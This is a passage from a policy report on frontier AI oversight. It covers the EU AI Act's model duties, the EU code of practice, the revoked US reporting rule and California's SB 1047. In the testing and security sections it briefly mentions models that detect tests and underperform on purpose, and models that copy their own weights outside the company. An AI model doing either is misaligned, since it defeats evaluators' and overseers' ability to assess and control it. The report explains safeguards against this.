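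The argument about permanence was harder to answer. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) objected that the duty would be "ongoing and indefinite". The Act refers to studies that assess industry, and a study normally ends. BIS replied that AI changes so quickly that it needed "an ongoing assessment", and the words "by regulation" in section 705 suggest that Congress expected some lasting rules. Rozman-Kendler's testimony describes a loose precedent, the yearly reports from defence exporters on the side deals that foreign governments demand when they buy weapons. But those reports are required under a separate section of the Act, in which Congress specifically asked for an annual account. That section could be evidence that the Act allows recurring duties, or that Congress creates them expressly when it wants them.

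The questions about misuse also stretched the definition of an industrial study. BIS argued that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use these models to make weapons, so the government had to know what the models could do. That concern is reasonable, but it seems to support a public safety law more than a survey of suppliers. No court settled the matter while the order was in force.

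### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The original order had been in force for less than 15 months. BIS had not issued a final rule by then, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect. The proposed rule had cited the original order as part of its authority, and after the revocation BIS no longer had an instruction to finish the rule.

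The revocation left in place section 705 and the older order that had delegated its powers to the Commerce Department. A later administration could have sent AI companies another survey, as long as Congress kept the Act in force. Rozman-Kendler had given September 2025 as the expiry date of these powers, and Lawfare reports a later extension to September 2026. In its own June 2026 order on the most advanced models, the Trump administration chose voluntary oversight instead.

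## The European Union's AI Act of 2024: notification, documentation and incident duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, six weeks before the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports. Because the Act is a statute, no single official can cancel it the way President Trump cancelled the American executive order. Most of the Act governs particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and medical devices. Chapter V governs general-purpose models themselves, and only the European Commission enforces it, through its AI Office.

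In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets this chapter. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the chapter authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Two tiers of models

Chapter V requires documentation for every general-purpose AI model. For models with systemic risk it adds duties of notification, testing, incident reporting and security.

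The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model with one billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, typically uses about that much compute. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The Act also covers models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP if they turn out to be broadly capable.

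A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The concern is large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure.

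The duties apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops or commissions a model and places it on the EU market under their own name. They apply wherever the provider is based, even if the model is free. A provider can place a model on the market by offering it as a download, through a paid API or in a chatbot. A developer that supplies a model only to a customer outside the EU can still become a provider if that customer sells a product containing it in the EU, unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU market. It is less clear how far the Act covers unreleased models, a question that became urgent in summer 2026.

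### Crossing the 10^25 threshold

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or it becomes known that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep counting the compute it uses. The Commission treats all the provider's work on a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model, so later fine-tuning can take the total over the threshold.

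The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. The American proposal did not specify how to treat numerical precision for clusters.

Even a punctual notice can arrive after the model has crossed the threshold. At the speeds in the earlier examples, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips carries out 4 × 10^19 operations per second:

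10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

A company that completed its plans a week before training could notify the Commission a week after training began and still meet the two-week deadline, although it would struggle to argue that it had acted "without delay". Article 52 does not require the company to wait for an answer before it continues training.

The provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It would usually do this by using benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

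Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must let the provider respond to a draft decision. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice and considers how far its compute total exceeds the threshold. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case for exemption each year as the leading models improve.

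The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* in The Brussels Times. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The extra duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 52*, a provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment after six months and, if that is unsuccessful, ask again six months later.

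If a model crosses the threshold and its provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so failing to notify does not delay them.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no date for the first list and does not specify what the entries must contain. Even a list of names would be useful, because many developers keep their compute totals secret, so outsiders cannot work out which models are subject to the extra duties.

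### What providers document, and for whom

| Document | Main contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Design, parameters, training data and methods, compute and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Additional technical documentation for systemic-risk models (Annex XI) | Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, changes such as fine-tuning, system architecture | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
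| Information for companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Intended tasks, capabilities and limits, input and output formats, technical requirements, training data | Those companies |
| Summary of training content | An overview of the training data, on the Commission's template | The public |

In the technical documentation, a provider must explain its main design choices and the assumptions behind them, where the training data came from, how it filtered the data and how it looked for bias. It must keep the documentation current for as long as the model is in use, but under Article 53 it has to submit it only if an authority asks.

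Companies that build on the model receive less information. Annex XII covers the number of parameters and the type and origin of the training data, but not the total compute, the energy used or the reasons for design choices. The public receives only the training summary, which is meant mainly to help copyright holders. Providers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, but Article 53 does not require them to publish it. Chapter V gives outsiders no right to see test results, security measures or incident reports.

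Article 78 protects the information authorities receive, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only data strictly necessary for their work. They must secure the data against intruders and delete them when they no longer need them. These rules address the American companies' complaint about reporting by email in principle, but the Act leaves the technical arrangements to the authorities.

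### The four added duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 first requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. They must carry out and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. The Act does not specify particular tests or a pass mark, and it allows providers to do the testing themselves rather than requiring independent evaluation.

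The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This work must continue throughout the model's life, and the Commission expects more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions.

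When a serious incident happens, the provider must document it and report it to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. National authorities receive the report too where appropriate. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, meaning finished products, and covers events that lead directly or indirectly to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
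- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them to an outside computer. Without this addition, a provider might not have to report stolen weights until somebody used them to cause harm. But the addition appears only in the guidelines, and a provider could challenge it in court.

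Article 55 requires providers to report without "undue delay" but sets no number of days. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category, Article 73 generally allows up to 15 days. In September 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on Article 73 reports that expressly excludes the Article 55 duty. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice accept specific deadlines, but the others must judge what delay is "undue".

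Finally, providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists risks including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, attempts to get around safety measures, and theft. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, and controlling digital and physical access.

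The Act does not tie "adequate" protection to a fixed grade, such as one of RAND's five security levels, so the AI Office will have to judge providers' defences case by case. The duty applies to the model's provider even if another company owns the data centre. A cloud company that only rents out chips has no duties under Chapter V, so a provider that trains on rented chips would have to secure this protection through its contract. The Act has no counterpart to the American plan for a register of large clusters.

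### Open-source and modified models

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies building on the model, and those based outside the EU do not need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights does not reveal what its developer trained it on.

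The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. The provider must publish the weights and explain the model's architecture and use, and anyone must be free to use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access or, in most cases, if it collects users' personal data in return for access. The licence can still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

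The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in the German magazine Digital Magazin, gives the example of Meta's openly published Llama 3 405B, which is well above the threshold by the Austrian regulator's estimate. The cybersecurity duty is of limited use for such a model once anyone can download the weights. It still matters before publication, when an attacker could steal the unfinished model or tamper with its training.

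Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the earlier example of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

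A company that makes a large enough modification to an ordinary general-purpose model must document only its own changes. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties of Article 55. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications in 2025 were large enough to trigger these duties.

A modification can be dangerous while using far less than a third of the original compute. The experiment mentioned earlier, for example, undid Llama 2's safety training for under $200. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could argue that a small modification qualifies. Anyone who had relied on the published one-third threshold would have a good counterargument. The Commission's reasoning instead suggests that the original provider should anticipate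 small modifications in its own risk assessment.

### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Commission prefers informal contact at first and encourages providers to talk to the AI Office during training. Its formal powers start with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026.

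If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can itself evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Such an evaluation is the closest thing in Chapter V to an independent audit, but it happens only if the Commission decides to begin one.

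Under Article 93 the Commission can then require a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall the model. A recall has limited effect once a model's weights are on thousands of private computers. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

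Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups with almost no revenue. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the breach was intentional or negligent, and it considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It can fine a provider for breaching the main duties, ignoring a request, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It does not have to use its other powers before imposing a fine.

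Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for searches of a company's premises, which would be a natural way to check physical security. Mondaq describes a separate power to inspect premises and interview people when investigating AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Many leading developers sell such systems, such as chatbots, so the AI Office may be able to enter some of their offices, but only when investigating those systems.

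Companies that build on a model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, and whistleblowers can report to the office through a channel the Commission has opened. An employee could use it to report that a provider left a failed test out of its documentation.

### Dates and the transition for older models

The duties of Chapter V have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission could designate models and decide on rebuttals from the same day, but its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines began a year later. A provider that was already training a model above the threshold on 2 August 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties and the power to fine took effect on these dates. The July 2026 amendments, known as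 the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not these duties or powers.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain those models, or make them unlearn data, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers that rely on this exemption must explain why in their copyright policy and training summary.

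The Commission defines a model broadly, which makes this transition more generous. Further training by the same provider does not create a new model. A company that released a model in June 2025 and kept improving it could therefore argue that a version from 2026 has until August 2027 to comply. The argument would fail for a model based on a new main training run.

### Whether 10^25 now catches too many models

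In an earlier Q&A on the Act, the European Commission wrote that only a handful of companies had models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. The article called the threshold outdated and said that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

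The objection is strong because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a cluster that can reach 10^25 FLOP in three days can train many far less advanced ones. Covering too many models is also more burdensome than it was under the American proposal, because Article 55 requires continuing evaluation, risk reduction and security as well as reports.

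Providers can use the rebuttal procedure to escape these duties, but only one model at a time. Each case takes up AI Office staff time, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, the presumption would miss more models that are highly capable for their compute. The Commission would have to find and designate those models itself, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Raising the threshold is therefore safer if the Commission improves its designation methods at the same time.

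LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal note on the Commission's plans. The note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do so without a new statute, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object before such an act takes effect. The Commission had not committed to a change when Bertuzzi wrote in April, and its online copy of the Act still gave 10^25 in late November 2026.

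## The European code of practice of July 2025: test results and security measures

Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, state-of-the-art testing and incident reports without undue delay, but it does not specify what a company must do. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that the Act is deliberately broad, so developers needed more concrete guidance. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides much of it.

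The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the transparency chapter, a company that builds on a signatory's model can ask for extra technical information and should normally receive it within 14 days, according to the text that one of the drafters keeps online (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments cover test results, security and incidents (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

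### A voluntary code for binding duties

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus enforcement against signatories on whether they followed the code.

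Signing does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, which is weaker than the presumption of compliance that the law firm UGGC Avocats described in *AI Act* (2025). A company could carry out every listed measure and still breach Article 55 if its security proved inadequate.

The Commission once had the power to give a code "general validity" across the EU, which might have extended its effect to companies that had not signed it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus removed this power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect".

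### Who signed and who did not

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, had signed the code by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. An earlier version of the European Commission's list had 28 names, and the current one has 21, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. None of the eight names that disappeared belongs to a leading developer. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered OpenAI's account of how its practices match the code on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

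Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign any of the code, so it has to show compliance this way for all its duties. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories either.

The Act does not define "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that a company could compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences. It also warns that companies that have not signed the code may receive more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

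The code therefore affects companies that reject it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the Commission draws on the code when assessing other approaches. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, concluded from the August 2026 requests that the office expected companies either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

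### The framework

Suppose a signatory notifies the Commission on 1 March that its new model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and plans to release it on 1 June. It first needs a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for assessing and reducing systemic risks. Its management must approve the framework within four weeks of the notice, by 29 March, and at least two weeks before the release. The AI Office must receive the full, unredacted text within five business days of approval.

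In this example, the AI Office would have the policy about eight weeks before the model's public release. The office could ask questions during that time, but the code does not require the office to approve the release.

The framework describes the company's risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and the safeguards the company would need at each one. It also estimates when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. A company that already has a framework can update it for a new model, and must reassess it at least every 12 months after the model's release.

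The code requires only a "high-level description" of the company's methods, which could mean very little. Based on the definitions in the code's glossary, METR (2025) interprets the phrase as including how the company will identify and analyse risks, decide which are acceptable, and put safeguards in place. The glossary also defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so a company that only copied its competitors' frameworks would not meet that standard.

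### Test results in the Model Report

Before releasing the model, the company must assess at least four risks from the Commission's list: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. For each risk, it works out how the harm might happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, using at least the skills and tools a likely attacker would have. They must also guard against the model detecting a test and deliberately performing badly. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of testing.

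The company must include the results in the Model Report and send it to the AI Office by the day of release. The report must contain all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored each test. Where applicable, it must also compare the results with human performance.

The company must also provide at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. The examples are a useful check on the scores, which do not show whether a model failed a hacking task because it could not do it, because it refused or because the testing software crashed. But five examples are too few to measure a rare behaviour. If a model does something in 5% of trials, there is about a 77% chance (0.95^5) that five random examples will all miss it. The AI Office would need to request a much larger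 sample to measure such behaviour.

The company must then justify its decision to release the model, explain its safety margin, and state the conditions that would invalidate this justification. It must also provide the model's specification, which sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published such documents. The company must also outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

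The report also covers the company's own use of the model, including to develop or test other models. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that the code does not specify how much to disclose about this use. They suggest reporting how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

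A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still provide an interim report giving its reasons for releasing the model and any material changes to systemic risk. The interim report does not have to include the test results, so the AI Office might receive them three weeks after the public starts using the model.

### Independent external evaluators

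Signatories must also have qualified outsiders test the model before release. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally, or be under its control. They should have enough time and computing power. Where appropriate, they should also have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to fulfil them. The Model Report includes any available reports by these evaluators, who decide whether to publish their findings.

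A company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when it looked for testers early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, meaning it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the company has no other reason to expect more risk.

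The earlier model can have gone on the market before the code existed, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore compare a new model with an old one for which it never wrote a Model Report. This comparison makes sense for small models, and the benchmark condition should prevent companies from using it for their most capable ones.

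Outside testing continues after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria that it writes and publishes.

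### Updates and the public summary

A company must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its justification for the release has become materially weaker, for example after a serious incident or because the model has gained access to new tools. If the company is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, so the model in the example would need one by 1 December. The six-month update is not required if the model has not changed or if the company will release a more capable one within a month.

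The public receives much less. Signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can omit commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its defences. The code sets no deadline for publication and requires no summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe. An outside researcher therefore cannot tell from a missing summary whether the company broke its commitment or decided that publication was unnecessary.

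### Security measures

A company must begin its security work by defining a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any others the company expects. The glossary describes the outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the company.

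Insiders include executives, disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The code also counts AI models as insiders, because a model with access to the company's systems could copy its own weights to another computer. The mandatory list does not include states, but a company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that it does not expect attacks from them.

The code then lists measures to meet the goal. The general ones are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and prompt software updates. The others are specific to AI developers:

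- **Weights:** The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy. It receives an alert if someone copies weights to a device outside its control, encrypts stored weights and restricts physical access to data centres.
- **Access:** It authorises only the people and software that need to reach the weights, and checks these permissions at least every six months. Security staff or automated tools review the software through which anyone can reach them, and limits on output make it slower to extract them.
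- **Insiders:** It checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could gain access to the weights. It isolates models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and inspects training data for signs of tampering.
- **Testing of defences:** It hires or assigns people to attack its systems, pays outsiders who find flaws, tests the integrity of its staff and keeps a security team to respond to intrusions.

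The measures for weights and access apply to every model whose weights the company has not published, including models that customers use online. They also protect weights while chips are using them, through hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated during processing. But the code requires this protection only "as appropriate", and companies can introduce measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. They can also replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same purpose.

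In the Model Report, the company must describe its Security Goal, all the measures it has taken and how they meet the goal. It must also compare the measures with relevant standards or guidance and justify any substitute measures.

The code requires outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company itself judges whether it is. This seems to me the weakest part of the security commitment, because a team that has overlooked a flaw is likely to overlook it again when it reviews its own work.

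A model is exempt from the whole commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But the code does not specify how to compare models with different strengths, and a model that is worse at most tasks could still be better at finding software flaws.

### RAND's security levels

The code names *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, as an example of guidance that companies can use for comparison. RAND grades security by the most capable attacker that a developer could probably stop:

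| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The code's minimum goal closely resembles RAND's SL3. It describes outside attackers in almost the same terms, with a budget in euros instead of dollars. But signatories do not have to reach an SL3 grade, and nobody certifies that they have met their own goal.

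Belfield's judgement that no company had reached SL3 dates from September 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for its model weights, designed to stop most attackers but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. SL3 covers insiders, so these measures might not have met it even if they worked as intended.

Charnock and colleagues report a more recent outside test, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks in 2026 attacking part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities. The test covered only part of one company's systems, so it cannot establish a security level, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing it. But it shows that a leading developer's own staff had missed weaknesses in its defences against insider threats from AI. The public evidence from 2025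 and 2026 does not establish that any developer has reached SL3.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The code replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for the first report. These deadlines run from the day the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
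| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the company is responding. While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an interim report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved and must include an analysis of the causes. The company sends all these reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

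If a company discovered on 1 June that someone had stolen its weights, its first report would be due by 6 June and an interim report by 4 July. If it resolved the incident on 20 July, its final report would be due by 18 September. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, including repairing the harm if possible. This qualification matters for stolen weights because it may be impossible to recover every copy.

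Signatories have to look for incidents by monitoring sources such as police and media reports and by making it easier for users to report problems. Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, need no separate report. They can still require a company to reassess its framework or update its Model Report.

### How the Commission interprets vague wording

Many of the measures depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret such wording in Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company manages systemic risk. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification.

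Measure 8.1 divides a company's risk management into four responsibilities. One group oversees it, and the managers who own the risks make the decisions and respond to incidents. A third group supports and monitors those managers, and a fourth gives the board assurance that the system works. A company must allocate these responsibilities "as suitable" for its structure, which could justify many arrangements.

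The study applies the methods lawyers use to interpret EU legislation. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related laws, and then the purpose of the measure. It also takes into account proportionality and the principle that an interpretation should make a rule effective. It then compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities and a checklist for companies.

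One passage of Measure 8.1 mentions internal auditors only "if available", but a later passage describes an arrangement that the code presumes to be sufficient, which includes an internal audit function "or equivalent". A company that read only the first passage could conclude that it does not need internal auditors. A company without an audit function or equivalent could still comply, but it would have to show that its own arrangement was suitable instead of relying on the presumption. The later passage is also stricter about conflicts of interest. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, though the code relaxes this for smaller companies.

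Such a study cannot bind a court, but it gives the AI Office and companies a shared starting point. The Commission commissioned or published a study on just one of the code's ten commitments, which shows how much interpretation the code needs.

### Whether the code demands too much or too little

Before the code was final, industry complained that it went further than the Act. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called some provisions too complex, inflexible and "beyond AI Act requirements". It argued that these provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit. Meta made a similar objection when it refused to sign the final version.

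The complaint has some basis in the text. Article 55 lets providers test their own models, whereas the code normally requires outside evaluators. Chapter V of the Act gives the public no right to see safety test results, while the code requires providers to publish a summary in some cases.

Supporters can reply that much of this was already normal practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with what leading companies had voluntarily promised or done, and found relevant statements from several companies for most of the measures. A published promise does not prove that a company keeps it, but it makes it harder to call the measure unworkable. Companies that object can also comply by other means and argue that a particular measure is unnecessary, although their choice is limited because the Commission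 uses the code to judge the alternatives.

The opposite complaint is that Measure 4.1 lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. But two companies could both satisfy that rule even if one set its limit where a model helps a novice make a biological weapon and the other where it helps a trained scientist. Companies can also express their estimates in words such as "moderate", which may mean something different at each company.

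GovAI found that, in practice, companies have considerable discretion over how they test for biological risks and report the results, so their evaluations are difficult to compare. It also found that companies paid less attention in their tests to special arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which give selected users access on different terms.

The code limits this discretion. A company must justify its tiers and include a safety margin, and it cannot proceed until it has reduced any risk it finds unacceptable. The AI Office sees the full reasoning and can compare companies. A common limit would also require agreement on how to measure these dangers, and the drafters acknowledged that the methods were still evolving.

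The AI Office has begun to narrow the choices. On 17 July 2026, a taskforce of signatories that it chairs discussed "marginal risk" clauses. These clauses let a company judge only the danger its model adds to that of models already available, so one careless release could lower the standard for everyone else. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the office will accept them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

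## California, 2024 to 2025: from a vetoed safety bill to a disclosure law

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models went well beyond disclosure. In August 2024 the legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have legally required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed Wiener's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which mostly requires developers to tell the public and the state how they manage such risks, and lets them choose the methods.

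### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against sophisticated attackers, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. It had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the Attorney General the full text on request. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

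The bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for most purposes inside the company, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the Attorney General. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents. If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill would also have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters.

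### Why Newsom vetoed it

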